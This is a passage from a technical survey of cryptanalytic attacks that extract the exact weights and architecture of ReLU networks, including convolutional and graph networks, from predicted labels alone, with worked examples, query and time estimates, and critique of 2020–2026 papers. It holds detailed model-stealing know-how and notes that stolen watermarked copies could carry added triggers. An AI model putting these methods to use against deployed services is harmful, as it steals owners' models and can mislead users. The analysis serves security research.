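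They then collected six combined vectors for each of the two narrower networks and 15 for the widest, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The number of independent vectors matched the number of persistent neurons. The space the vectors spanned differed from the true space by an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

The method's weaknesses include the size of its search. Searching all triples of n bends takes on the order of n³ tests. The 300,000 dual points that Chen, Tang and colleagues used for the second layer of their MNIST network would form about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ triples. Ito and colleagues recommend starting from one convincing pair or triple and adding bends one at a time, which helps if the attacker finds one early.

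An ordinary neuron can also look persistent if it is active at every bend in the group. If all three bends in the example had a positive x₁, then y₁ would always equal x₁, and the attacker couldn't divide the total weight of 3 between the two. The attacker therefore needs next-layer neurons whose bends cover both states of every recovered neuron. If there aren't enough of these, Ito and colleagues suggest treating the neuron as persistent, which makes the copy less accurate.

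They also call both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can find dual points without measurement errors. It remains an open question whether the attack can recover persistent neurons from realistic label measurements in a deep network.

Attacks that read logits can't recover a persistent neuron directly either, because it leaves no kink in the outputs that an attacker could find. Ito and colleagues expect a version of cross-layer extraction to work in this setting, but leave it to future work.

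### Polynomial in which quantity

Let q be the smallest share of inputs on which any neuron the attacker must recover is in its rarer state. The number of bends the attacker must collect and the number of queries both grow in proportion to 1/q. The pairwise sorting then takes time proportional to 1/q². The query count and sorting time are therefore polynomial in the size of the network only if 1/q is too.

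In June 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues still described the 2025 attack as polynomial "in theory". Their formula for its sorting complexity doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't give the number of dual points the attacker needs.

In the rough calculation for untrained networks, the most one-sided of d neurons has an average about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero. This makes 1/q grow roughly as d^(c/(1 − c)), which is about d^1.5 in the fourth layer, d^2.8 in the sixth and d^4.2 in the eighth. At any fixed depth, the attack would therefore stay polynomial in the width, but each added layer would raise the exponent. At a fixed width, 1/q grows at least exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues didn't measure how q changes with width, so their experiments support only the claim about depth.

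With cross-layer extraction, the attacker can choose the threshold q rather than having the network determine it. They recover the neurons that switch more often than q and treat the rest as persistent or dead. For a network with 5,000 hidden neurons, q = 2 × 10⁻⁶ would keep the share of inputs with an unexpected state below 1%, even if every neuron were treated as persistent or dead. Finding one bend of a neuron just above this threshold could take about 600 million random searches, which is a lot of computation but doesn't grow exponentially with depth. An approximate copy may therefore be possible in polynomial time where an exact one is not, although Ito and colleagues don't prove a polynomial bound.

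### Networks that no attack can copy efficiently

Learning theory shows that some networks are hard to learn, but these results depend on what the learner is allowed to do. Carlini and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons with sign activations can fit a given set of examples. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every set of examples. In the theorem's setting, an adversary chooses the examples and the learner can't make queries, so it doesn't rule out efficient label-only extraction, where the attacker chooses the inputs.

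A simple construction does rule out an efficient attack on every ReLU network. The owner picks a secret string s of k bits. For each input xᵢ, the first layer has the neurons ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(xᵢ − 1). Their difference cᵢ equals xᵢ limited to the range from 0 to 1. The second layer has a single neuron, and the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(½ − Σ |cᵢ − sᵢ|) − ¼.

A ReLU network can compute this exactly, because |cᵢ − sᵢ| is either cᵢ or 1 − cᵢ, depending on the secret bit. The label is 1 only if the values cᵢ are within a total distance of ¼ of s. No query can be that close to two different strings, so each query with label 0 rules out at most one string. For k = 80, the network has only 161 hidden neurons, but an attacker needs about 2⁷⁹ queries on average to first see label 1. Logits hardly help, because the output is exactly −¼ until a query comes within ½ of s.

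This argument holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and can submit any real numbers. It is similar to the construction by Jagielski and colleagues, which limits each input to a fixed set of values. But the argument rules out only attacks that must produce an exact copy of every possible network. The second-layer neuron is inactive on almost all inputs, and a copy that always answers 0 would almost never be wrong.

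Networks that compute a block cipher with a secret key are a harder case. If the cipher is secure, its outputs on inputs made of 0s and 1s look random to anyone without the key, so a copy that predicted new labels even somewhat better than chance would break the cipher. But the cipher's security doesn't by itself rule out extraction, because an attacker who can submit any real number can also query the network between 0 and 1, where the cipher doesn't determine the network's behaviour and the answers may reveal the weights.

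## Convolutional and graph networks, and networks of unknown architecture

The attacks described so far assume that the layers are fully connected and that the attacker knows their number and widths. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, in which many neurons use the same few weights. In 2026, several groups adapted the label-only attack to these layers, and others looked for ways to work out an unknown architecture during the extraction.

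### One kernel at many positions

A convolutional neuron takes its input from a small patch of the image. The neurons of one channel cover different patches but share one set of weights, called the kernel, and one bias. The first layer of LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998, receives a 32 × 32 image and has six channels, each with a 5 × 5 kernel. Each kernel fits into the image at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so the layer has 4,704 neurons but only 150 weights and six biases. A fully connected layer with the same input and as many neurons would have 4.8 million weights.

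A pooling step then shrinks each channel by replacing each small window of neuron outputs, typically 2 × 2, with the window's average (average pooling) or maximum (max pooling).

A convolutional neuron is an ordinary neuron with most of its weights, those outside its patch, set to zero. At a bend in a fully connected network, the neuron's weights are an unknown combination of the two measured normals, and the attacker needs a second bend to find that combination. In a convolutional layer, the attacker can find it from one bend by choosing the combination in which the two normals cancel outside the patch.

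A one-dimensional example has five inputs, the kernel (1, 2) and the bias −1, which gives four neurons:

v₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, v₂ = x₂ + 2x₃ − 1, v₃ = x₃ + 2x₄ − 1, v₄ = x₄ + 2x₅ − 1.

Max pooling takes the larger output of the first two neurons and the larger output of the last two. The network computes

f(x) = max(ReLU(v₁), ReLU(v₂)) + 2·max(ReLU(v₃), ReLU(v₄)) − 4.

At the boundary point (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the four values are 0, −1, 1 and 2, so neuron 1 is switching. If the attacker scales each measured normal so that its first nonzero entry is 1, the normals are (1, 2, 0, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 2). The first normal is twice the second on inputs 4 and 5, so subtracting twice the second from the first leaves (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), which contains the kernel (1, 2). Since v₁ is zero at this point, 1·1 + 2·0 + b = 0, and the bias b is −1.

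The attacker doesn't need to know where the patch is, because they can look for the factor that makes the most entries cancel. In the first layer of LeNet-5, a ReLU bend changes the normal at only 25 of the 1,024 inputs. One bend is therefore enough in principle to recover the kernel for all 784 positions. The neurons of a channel also share a sign, so the two convolutional layers have 22 unknown signs for 6,304 neurons.

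### Bends that no ReLU causes

Max pooling bends the decision boundary in places where no neuron switches on or off. At the boundary point (1, 1, 1, −2, 2) in the example, the neurons' values are 2, 2, −4 and 1, so neurons 1 and 2 tie for the largest output in their window. The network passes on v₁ on one side of the tie and v₂ on the other, so the boundary changes direction although both neurons stay active.

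The normals here are (1, 2, 0, 2, 4) and (0, 1, 2, 2, 4), and their difference is (1, 1, −2, 0, 0). An attacker who treated this as a ReLU bend would recover a neuron that doesn't exist. The difference is actually the weight row of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2. For a kernel (k₁, k₂), this is

(k₁, k₂ − k₁, −k₂, 0, 0),

so the kernel is again (1, 2). The shared bias cancels in the tie, but the attacker can get it from a ReLU bend.

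Max pooling also hides many ReLU bends. A neuron that switches on has no effect if another neuron in its window already has a larger output, so the bend appears only if all the others are inactive. If the four neurons of a 2 × 2 window were each active half the time, independently, only one switch in eight would be visible.

Ties should make persistent neurons easier to handle. A channel whose neurons are always active never causes a ReLU bend, but which of its neurons has the largest value still depends on the input, and the kernel can be recovered from the points where two of them tie. The ties don't reveal the bias, but the copy can absorb it into the next layer's biases, as in cross-layer extraction.

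### Attacks on average pooling

Average pooling is linear, so it adds no bends and hides none within a window. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) published the first label-only attack on convolutional networks, for those with average pooling. They wrote each convolution as a large matrix with repeated entries and sorted the bends by neuron, as in a fully connected network.

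Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work with whole channels instead. Their attack has four steps:

1. Find dual points.
2. Recover the signature that all the neurons of a channel share, using singular value decomposition.
3. Determine the sign of each channel.
4. Remove the recovered layer and repeat the procedure on the next one, absorbing the unknown scale of each channel into the later weights.

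The attack keeps a shortlist of candidates and searches for the best combination. It relies on a "retained-candidate assumption", which apparently means that the correct candidates are still on the shortlist. It does not require fully connected layers, but the attacker still has to know the architecture, and the network must use ReLUs and average pooling.

Li, Gong and colleagues tested the attack on one- and two-dimensional versions of MNIST and on colour images from CIFAR-10. In every case the copy's predictions matched the victim's on all the test inputs, though this is weaker evidence that the weights were recovered than a small error in the weights themselves.

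They also copied networks with a watermark, which lets an owner recognise a stolen model by its behaviour. The copies kept the watermark, but an attacker could add triggers that make a copy misbehave on chosen inputs without erasing it. Users might then trust the manipulated copy because it seems to come from the owner.

### A kernel-centred attack on max pooling

Chen, Tang and colleagues describe their attack as the first on max-pooling networks that uses only labels. It combines bends from different neurons, and from both ReLUs and ties, to solve for one kernel. For a layer with one channel, it works as follows:

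1. The attacker finds bends from labels, measures the two normals at each, and converts them to the target layer's inputs.
2. From each pair of normals, they compute the Approximate Signature Vector, the estimate of a neuron's weights introduced earlier for sorting bends.
3. They compare the zeros in this vector with the patch of every neuron in the layer. If no patch fits, they try every pair of neurons that share a pooling window. This identifies the kind of bend and its position.
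4. Each direction δ in the dual space then gives an equation for the kernel K. At a ReLU bend of neuron t, it is K·δₜ = 0, where δₜ is the part of δ within the neuron's patch. At a tie between neurons p and q, it is K·(δₚ − δ_q) = 0.
5. The attacker combines the equations from all the bends and solves for the kernel up to a factor.

With several channels, the zeros don't show which channel a bend belongs to, because all channels use the same patches. So the attacker also has to group the bends by kernel.

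By Chen, Tang and colleagues' own formula, the estimate in step 2 preserves the zeros of the true weights only approximately, although they write that it "strictly preserves" them. At the tie in the example, the estimate is a multiple of (1, 1.12, −1.76, 0.24, 0.48), whose last two entries should be zero. With more inputs, the error becomes small. If the normals pointed in random directions, the false entries in LeNet-5's first layer would be about 0.001, compared with about 0.2 for the kernel's own entries. A threshold can easily separate the two, but in a very small layer the patterns could be ambiguous.

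The paper illustrates the advantage of combining positions with a layer of 36 neurons in nine 2 × 2 windows. This layer has 36 kinds of ReLU bend and 54 kinds of tie, since each window has six pairs of neurons, for a total of 90. An attacker who needs two bends of the same kind may have to collect as many as 91. If all the kinds are equally common, a random search finds its first repeat after about 13 bends on average, and sooner if some are more common than others. Combining positions probably helps more in the second layer, where each bend gives weights only for the active inputs, because a weight missing at one position can be recovered at another.

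The table compares the label-only results, including those that Chen, Tang and colleagues list for the attack of Sun and colleagues:

| | Small network | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | max | max | average |
| Convolutional layers covered | both | both | second |
| Kernel weights in these layers | 50 | 2,550 | 2,400 |
| Label queries | 342 million | 2.1 billion | 5.4 billion |
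| Time | 1.5 hours | 12.7 hours | 191 hours |
| Largest parameter error | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The times in the last column come from the earlier paper, and the pooling differs too, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of the new method. The query counts are large for so few weights. At 40 queries per ratio, 342 million queries would be enough to measure both normals at about 4,000 bends, far more than are needed to solve for 50 weights. Many bends presumably come from other layers or give no usable estimate.

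These experiments are more realistic than the same team's tests on fully connected networks because the team found the bends from labels alone and attacked the second layer using the weights it had recovered for the first, including their errors. The team describes sign recovery as straightforward for convolutional networks. With at most 16 channels in a layer, an attacker could even try every combination of signs.

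The attack doesn't require fully connected layers and allows max pooling. It still assumes a known architecture, ReLUs, unrestricted real inputs and high precision. The largest target was the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, which contain about 2,600 of the roughly 62,000 parameters in the usual modern version. An attacker would still have to recover the remaining parameters, which are in the fully connected layers that follow, with the methods of the earlier sections.

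### Counting neurons and layers

The unknown architecture of a fully connected network consists of the number of layers and the width of each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes a label-only approach that Carlini and colleagues propose in the extended version of their 2025 paper. The attacker collects many dual points, groups them by neuron and counts the groups that belong to the first layer, which gives that layer's width. After recovering the layer, the attacker removes its bends and repeats the count on the rest. When the recovered layers account for every bend, the attacker also knows the depth.

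An attacker who knows that a layer has 256 neurons can stop searching after finding 256 groups. One who doesn't know the number has to judge from the sizes of the groups whether any neurons are still missing. If every neuron were equally likely to turn up, an average of ten bends per neuron would leave about a 12% chance that some neuron in the layer had fewer than two. But neurons that rarely switch turn up much less often, and the attacker can't tell whether any of them have yet to appear.

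Cross-layer extraction can count a layer's persistent neurons when its width is unknown, and missing a dead neuron doesn't matter. But false groups, formed from bends in deeper layers, make the layer look wider than it is.

The 2026 paper solves the problem for an attacker who sees raw outputs. The attacker guesses a width of 1, runs part of the extraction, and increases the guess until there are signs that it is correct. One sign is in the next layer's weights. The attack sorts its groups by size and keeps as many as the guessed width. If the true width is 3 and the guess is 5, the last two groups are false neurons, and their weights in the next layer are zero. A recovered weight vector might then be (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 0, 0), and the two trailing zeros show that the guess is two too high.

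The other sign is the result of a test that compares the network's outputs at three chosen inputs. If the guessed width is correct, exactly one of two pairs has equal outputs, and if it is too small, neither does. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell that two outputs are equal, so can't use this test. The trailing zeros could still be usable, because a label-only attack also recovers the next layer's weights, where a false neuron's entry should be zero.

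The paper reports complete extractions of many fully connected ReLU networks, including some with layers wider than the ones before them. These extractions don't assume a known architecture, but they require raw outputs, so they don't show that labels alone are enough when the architecture is unknown. According to the paper, there is no known complete extraction of a deep network from labels that tests the counting idea.

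### Reading the design of a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer has more unknown settings, but the recovered weight vectors show most of them directly. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) arrange each vector as an image and examine where its nonzero entries lie.

| Setting | Evidence in the recovered vectors |
|---|---|
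| Layer type | A vector confined to part of the image indicates a convolutional layer |
| Kernel size | A ReLU bend gives a solid square as wide as the kernel |
| Stride (the step between positions) | The smallest distance between the starting points of two squares |
| Padding (zeros added around the image) | Squares cut off at the edge of the image |
| Number of channels | The number of different kernels, after rescaling |
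| Max-pooling window | The largest offset between two tied patches, in strides, plus 1 |
| Average-pooling window | Blocks of equal entries in the next layer's vectors |

For example, with 5 × 5 kernels, a stride of 1 and 2 × 2 max pooling, two tied patches can be one step apart both horizontally and vertically. Such a diagonal tie fills a 6 × 6 square except for two opposite corners. The shortest filled stretch along the edge is five entries long, which gives the kernel size. Ties also show that the layer uses max pooling, and the spacing between the pooling windows gives the pooling stride.

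Bends from deeper layers can interfere with the measurement, because their vectors cover several joined patches. Neurons in fully connected layers normally give vectors that cover the entire image. To find the target layer's bends, the attacker looks for vectors that repeat the same kernel up to a constant factor. The entries where two tied patches overlap are differences of kernel entries, so the attacker compares only the entries outside the overlap.

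"Feedback-agnostic" refers only to this analysis. The shape of a recovered vector should be the same whether the attacker obtained it from raw outputs or from labels, so the same rules apply to both. The attacker still needs a separate method to produce the vectors. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for this step is

F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x),

where F is the vector of logits and δ a small change to the input. They apply it to dual points as well, but a label-only attacker can't evaluate it. They have to measure the two normals instead and find the combination that cancels outside the patch, as in the one-dimensional example.

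For the label-only tests, Liu and colleagues used the attack of Chen, Tang and colleagues to produce the vectors. They recovered the exact architecture of a small network and of a LeNet-5 variant, and report that the parameters were as accurate as in the original attack. The analysis needs no separate queries because it reuses vectors that the extraction already computes.

These two networks differ only in their numbers of channels. Both have two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 kernels, stride 1, no padding and 2 × 2 max pooling. The team also built a more varied network, with three convolutional layers, two kernel sizes, two strides, layers with and without padding, and a different pooling choice in each layer. They recovered all of these settings, but from raw outputs rather than labels. The experiments did not test whether measured normals are accurate enough to identify padding or average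 pooling from labels.

The attack does not assume that the attacker knows the hidden layers. It still assumes unrestricted real inputs, 64-bit arithmetic, ReLUs and the usual order of convolutional layers before fully connected ones. Liu and colleagues refer to earlier work for finding the widths of the fully connected layers, and the only label-only proposal they cite is the counting idea of Carlini and colleagues.

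### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In a common design, each layer combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies ReLUs. The layer uses the same matrix for every node, much as a convolutional channel uses the same kernel at every position.

If the links stay fixed, a ReLU graph network that averages neighbouring nodes' features is piecewise linear in those features, so the decision boundary for a node's label again bends where a ReLU switches. If a first-layer neuron has weights w and averages a node with one neighbour, its weight vector over all the features in the graph is (w/2, w/2) for these two nodes and zero elsewhere. As with a convolutional patch, these zeros can help the attacker correctly combine the boundary's normals on either side of the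 bend, and each neighbour's features provide another copy of w.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, drop the assumption that the victim classifies each input independently. Their attack still needs the victim to label queries they choose. They attacked networks for ogbn-arxiv, a standard citation graph. The largest had 10,660 parameters, about four times as many as the convolutional part of LeNet-5. The attack used 48.68 million node queries, and the copy gave the same label as the victim on all 8,171 nodes in the evaluation.

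If those nodes are a random sample, the rate of disagreement on similar nodes is below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. This result doesn't show how accurate the weights are, or whether the copy would still agree if the features or links changed. In related work, *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends cryptanalytic extraction to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence.

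## Queries and running time compared with attacks that see scores

A label carries so little information that even a perfect attack would need millions of them to copy a large network. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2025 has 935,370 parameters, which take up about 60 million bits as 64-bit numbers. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.32 bits. If the parameters could have any values, simple arithmetic gives a minimum of

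935,370 × 64 / 3.32 ≈ 18 million queries.

The numbers that labels can't determine hardly change this, because they account for less than 0.1% of the parameters. They are the scale of each of the 832 hidden neurons, the overall scale and 65 numbers in the output layer. Precision matters more, and an attacker who wanted only 18 bits of each parameter would need at least 5 million queries.

Each query near a boundary has only two likely answers, so it gives at most one bit, and recovering 60 million bits takes at least 60 million queries. An attacker who reads ten 64-bit logits gets up to 640 bits per query, which lowers the minimum to about 94,000 queries. An attack based on binary search needs more queries than either minimum.

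### An estimate for the 2025 attack

The attack on the CIFAR-10 network would need thousands of times more than 60 million queries. Measuring the two normals at one of its dual points takes about 246,000 label queries, and the later layers can require a million dual points or more. For a million, the arithmetic gives

1,000,000 × 246,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ queries.

No measured total exists for comparison, because Carlini and colleagues computed the normals from the network's weights and reported no query count.

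Another group's experiment suggests that the estimate is reasonable. Chen, Tang and colleagues attacked the second layer of their 64-input MNIST network with labels alone, using about 1.8 billion queries for 300,000 dual points, or 6,000 queries per dual point. The same arithmetic gives 2 × 64 × 40 = 5,120.

Most of the 2.5 × 10¹¹ queries would repeatedly measure the same first-layer weights, because every normal is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight rows. An attacker could avoid much of this repetition by recovering the first layer before collecting the other bends. If that required 5,000 bends, it would use about 1.2 billion queries. Each later normal would then have at most 255 unknown ratios instead of 3,071, so a million more dual points would take about 20 billion queries. The total would be less than a tenth of the original estimate, but any error in the first layer would affect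 every later normal.

### What attacks on logits have achieved

The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the 784-128-1 network, which has about 100,000 parameters, from roughly 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the victim's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. On a network with about 4,000 parameters, the attack used about 370,000 queries and had a worst-case error of 2⁻⁴⁰. It took about 30 queries per parameter on the larger network and 90 on the smaller one.

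For most deep networks, the 2020 attack had to search through all combinations of neuron signs, which takes exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2024) replaced that search with a statistical test on the logits. They reported that it took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. This time doesn't cover a complete extraction, because they relied on the 2020 attack for the signatures.

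Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the two methods into a complete attack. They extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes for earlier methods. Recovering signatures took most of that time. They recommended trying all sign combinations for the few neurons whose signs were hard to determine. Carlini and colleagues point out that the networks in these experiments had at most 100 hidden neurons and one output, and doubt that the approach will scale to much larger networks.

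*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), presented at Eurocrypt 2026, is the most recent of these attacks on logits. Ito and colleagues credit it with showing that complete extraction of trained networks is feasible from logits. They also say it left open how to recover weights that never affect where their neuron switches, which the attack can't find at that neuron's critical points.

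Suppose two first-layer neurons output y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3), and a second-layer neuron computes

z = y₁ + 5y₂ − 1.

This neuron switches at x₁ = 1, where y₂ is zero, so its critical points contain no information about the weight 5. But the weight matters at larger inputs, because z grows six times as fast once x₁ passes 3. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. In their experiments, unreachable weights reduced the share of each layer that the attack recovered, especially in the deeper layers.

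### Why labels cost more

Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack come from binary search, because measuring a normal takes about 40 times as many queries as measuring a gradient. For a first-layer neuron, both kinds of attack make two of these measurements at each point where the neuron switches on or off, one on each side.

Using bends instead of ordinary critical points adds less. A label-only attacker needs two bends per neuron instead of one critical point, but the difference is smaller than a factor of two because both attackers find neurons at random and see some of them many times. If all 256 first-layer neurons of the CIFAR-10 network were equally likely to turn up, finding each neuron once would take about 1,570 critical points, while finding each one twice would take about 2,100 bends. This factor of 1.3 brings the total difference for the first layer to a factor of about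 50. Locating a bend takes too few queries to affect the comparison.

By the same calculation, a label-only attacker would need roughly 950 bends to find each of the 784-128-1 network's 128 neurons twice. Each bend would take 2 × 784 × 40 = 62,720 queries, for a total of about 60 million, or 20 times the 3 million that the 2020 attack used. This estimate assumes that every neuron bends the decision boundary in at least two suitable places and that all are equally easy to find.

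Scores can remove the need for binary search even when the service hides the logits, because they reveal the exact differences between the logits. Rounding the scores to three decimals removes this advantage. For a two-class network and a score of 0.705, the rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 0.0024 in f, which would be much larger than the changes that attacks on logits measure. But rounding doesn't protect against a label-only attack, because that attack uses only the predicted class.

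### What ran in the 2025 demonstration

The CIFAR-10 network in the 2025 experiment classified 52% of test images correctly, close to the usual 53% or so for fully connected ReLU networks on this task. Carlini and colleagues ran the signature recovery in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a graphics processor. They reported a time of about 8.5 hours for the sign recovery.

These times cover only part of the attack. In nearly every step, the experiment used information that a label-only attacker wouldn't have:

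| Step | What the attacker has to do | What the experiment did |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring normals for the signatures | search for the boundary with label queries | computed gradients from the known weights |
| Sorting bends by neuron | compare all pairs of bends | took the neurons' identities from the victim |
| Moving to the next layer | use the recovered weights, with their errors | used the exact weights |
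| Starting the sign recovery | use bends and normals already measured | supplied the points and normals in advance |
| Walking along the boundary | detect bends from labels | read neuron switches from inside the network |

Carlini and colleagues disclosed most of these shortcuts. They divided the signature time into finding dual points, sorting them and combining their dual spaces, and stated that the 16 hours excluded sorting. They later checked the sorting test separately. The information about neuron identities and internal switches comes from later papers by Chen, Tang and colleagues and by Ito and colleagues.

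The 8.5 hours is also an estimate. Carlini and colleagues multiplied the average time per neuron by the number of 64-neuron batches in each layer. This gave 15 minutes for the first layer, 2.5 hours for the second, 5 hours for the third and 40 minutes for the fourth. The second layer's figure includes an extra batch for the neurons that needed another run.

Real label queries might not have made the experiment impossibly slow. One evaluation of this network takes about 935,000 multiplications, so 2.5 × 10¹¹ queries take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications. A machine that sustained 10¹³ multiplications per second would finish in six or seven hours, although real programs rarely run at full speed. Measuring the coordinates of a normal in parallel saves time. Sorting the bends was a bigger obstacle, since later estimates suggest the original test would have taken years.

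An attacker who has to query someone else's server would need almost eight years to make the same number of queries at 1,000 answers per second.

In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues write that their method extracted all the parameters of the network. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and leave a complete implementation to future work. The experiment supports the more cautious account, because it showed that the calculations give accurate weights and correct signs when their inputs are accurate, but didn't measure how many queries or how much time it takes to obtain those inputs from labels.

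### The first complete attack on trained deep networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues published what is, to the best of their knowledge, the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks. They trained each victim network, which had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 16 neurons and ten outputs, for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Victim | Bends collected | Label queries | Active hidden neurons recovered | Time for signatures | Agreement on random inputs |
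|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 93 | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 95 | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

More than 99.9% of the queries went into collecting the bends and measuring their normals. The later steps took between 0.8 million and 20 million queries. Ito and colleagues don't report how long the collection took, so the times in the table leave out what was probably the longest part of the attack. At 1,000 queries per second, the collection would take two months for the networks with four hidden layers and more than three years for those with six.

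The two target networks have about 13,500 and 14,100 parameters, so the attacks used roughly 390,000 and 7.5 million label queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the 2020 attack on logits. Both ratios are far larger than the factor of 50 estimated for a first layer. One reason is that these networks are deeper, and the attack has to collect enough bends for every layer.

Going from four to six hidden layers increased the number of parameters by 4% but multiplied the number of queries by 20. The increase in queries comes directly from the number of bends Ito and colleagues chose to collect. When they tried 20,000 bends on the deeper networks, a layer could end up with fewer than 16 genuine signatures, sometimes because of dead neurons. They don't identify the smallest number of bends that would have worked, so the factor of 20 doesn't show how quickly the number of queries must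 grow with depth.

Each bend took about 265,000 queries, or 170 for each coordinate of the two normals. That is more than four times the 40 queries per ratio in the earlier estimates. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Failed searches, the walk along the boundary and the need for higher precision probably account for some of it. At the same rate, a million dual points of the CIFAR-10 network would take about 10¹² queries instead of 2.5 × 10¹¹.

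It seems possible to use far fewer queries. Ito and colleagues collected all the bends before recovering any layer, so they measured every normal in all 784 input coordinates. Once the attacker knows the weights of the first layer's 16 neurons, a new normal has at most 15 unknown ratios. If each ratio still took 170 queries, the total might fall from 106 billion queries to two or three billion. This calculation is untested and assumes that the recovered first layer is accurate enough to use in this way. Ito and colleagues name more efficient collection as an important direction for future work.

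### How the attack filled in missing weights

Even 400,000 bends weren't enough to recover every weight, because some inputs to a neuron were inactive at all of that neuron's collected bends. Ito and colleagues handled the remaining weights in two ways.

The first was to look for a better bend. The attacker starts at a known bend of the target neuron and moves along the crease where the target's critical hyperplane meets the decision boundary, in the direction that increases the value of the inactive neuron in the previous layer. When that neuron is about to switch on, the attacker takes a small step past the switching point and searches nearby for a new bend of the target. A neuron in a later layer can change state along the way and spoil the search, so the attacker tries up to 16 starting points.

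No search of this kind can find an unreachable weight. In the earlier example, y₂ is zero wherever the second-layer neuron switches, so the attacker can't find the weight 5 from that neuron's bends. The attacker instead uses a third-layer neuron that switches at a point where x₁ is above 3. If this neuron gives z a weight v, its critical surface contains the terms v·y₁ and 5v·y₂. The attacker already knows that the weight of y₁ in z is 1, so the first term gives v and the second then gives the weight 5. Cross-layer extraction for persistent neurons uses the same idea, but here most of the target's weights are already known. None of the four victims had a persistent neuron, so the experiments didn't test whether the technique can recover one, which was its original purpose.

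To reject decision-boundary normals that look like neurons, the attacker converts each candidate's weights back to the input space at every bend in the group and compares them with the two measured normals. If they line up at almost every bend, the candidate is probably a normal. Ito and colleagues count a cosine of at least 0.97 as a match and reject the group if more than 99% of its bends match. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results in their experiments. An attacker can't check thresholds against the victim's true weights but could tune them on similar networks of their own.

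### How accurate the copies are

Ito and colleagues scaled every weight vector to length 1 and found a largest error of 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ in the hidden layers of the four copies. Chen, Tang and colleagues got much smaller errors, about 10⁻¹¹ or less, but they attacked a different network and started with the earlier layers known exactly.

A theorem by Biswas and colleagues shows how errors pass from layer to layer. Suppose each direction that the attacker measures in a dual space has an error of at most t. The matrix F, which carries it through the recovered layers, has an error of at most p and stretches no direction by more than a factor L. Each converted direction then has an error of at most

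p + L·t + p·t.

Let ε be the square root of the sum of the squares of these errors, and let δ be the smallest positive singular value of the exact converted directions. The angle between the recovered and true weight vectors satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ 2ε/δ.

With 1,000 directions, L = 1, δ = 0.01 and t = 10⁻⁹, the sine is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶ if the earlier matrix is exact. If the matrix has an error of 10⁻⁶, the bound rises to 0.006. The attacker can reduce t with a few more queries per ratio, but this doesn't help once p dominates. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. The theorem also requires the directions to determine the weight vector completely.

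Small weight errors don't fully explain the agreement figures. Ito and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreements may come from numerical errors or from almost-dead neurons that the copy leaves out. Numerical errors are the more likely cause, because the attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons of the MNIST network with four hidden layers, and that copy still had the lowest agreement of the four networks, at 98.48%. The published error covers only the hidden layers' weights, so the biases or the output layer may have larger errors.

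The agreement figures also come from random Gaussian inputs, which look like noise, so they don't show how often the copies agree with the victims on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. If a victim gave most noisy images the same label, even an inaccurate copy could agree with it on most of them.

### Combining extraction with training

*Extraction meets Distillation*, an October 2026 working draft by Biswas and colleagues, takes partly recovered weights and trains the rest of the copy to imitate the victim network's labels, a method called distillation. The recovery isn't exact, and Biswas and colleagues call it "assisted extraction" because several steps use information from inside the victim.

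The method works as follows:

1. The attacker finds dual points and recovers weight directions. The software reads gradients and logit gaps, uses hidden activations to sort the bends, and uses the victim's true weights for the earlier layers. It also compares the recovered directions with the true ones when deciding which to accept.
2. The attacker assigns signs. One method is the boundary walk. Others try different combinations of signs and keep those that bring the copy's predictions closer to stored labels from the victim. These methods sometimes accept a worse combination, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
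3. The attacker estimates the biases from the dual points and fits an output layer to the labels.
4. Training adjusts the remaining parameters, while a mask on the updates protects the directions already recovered.

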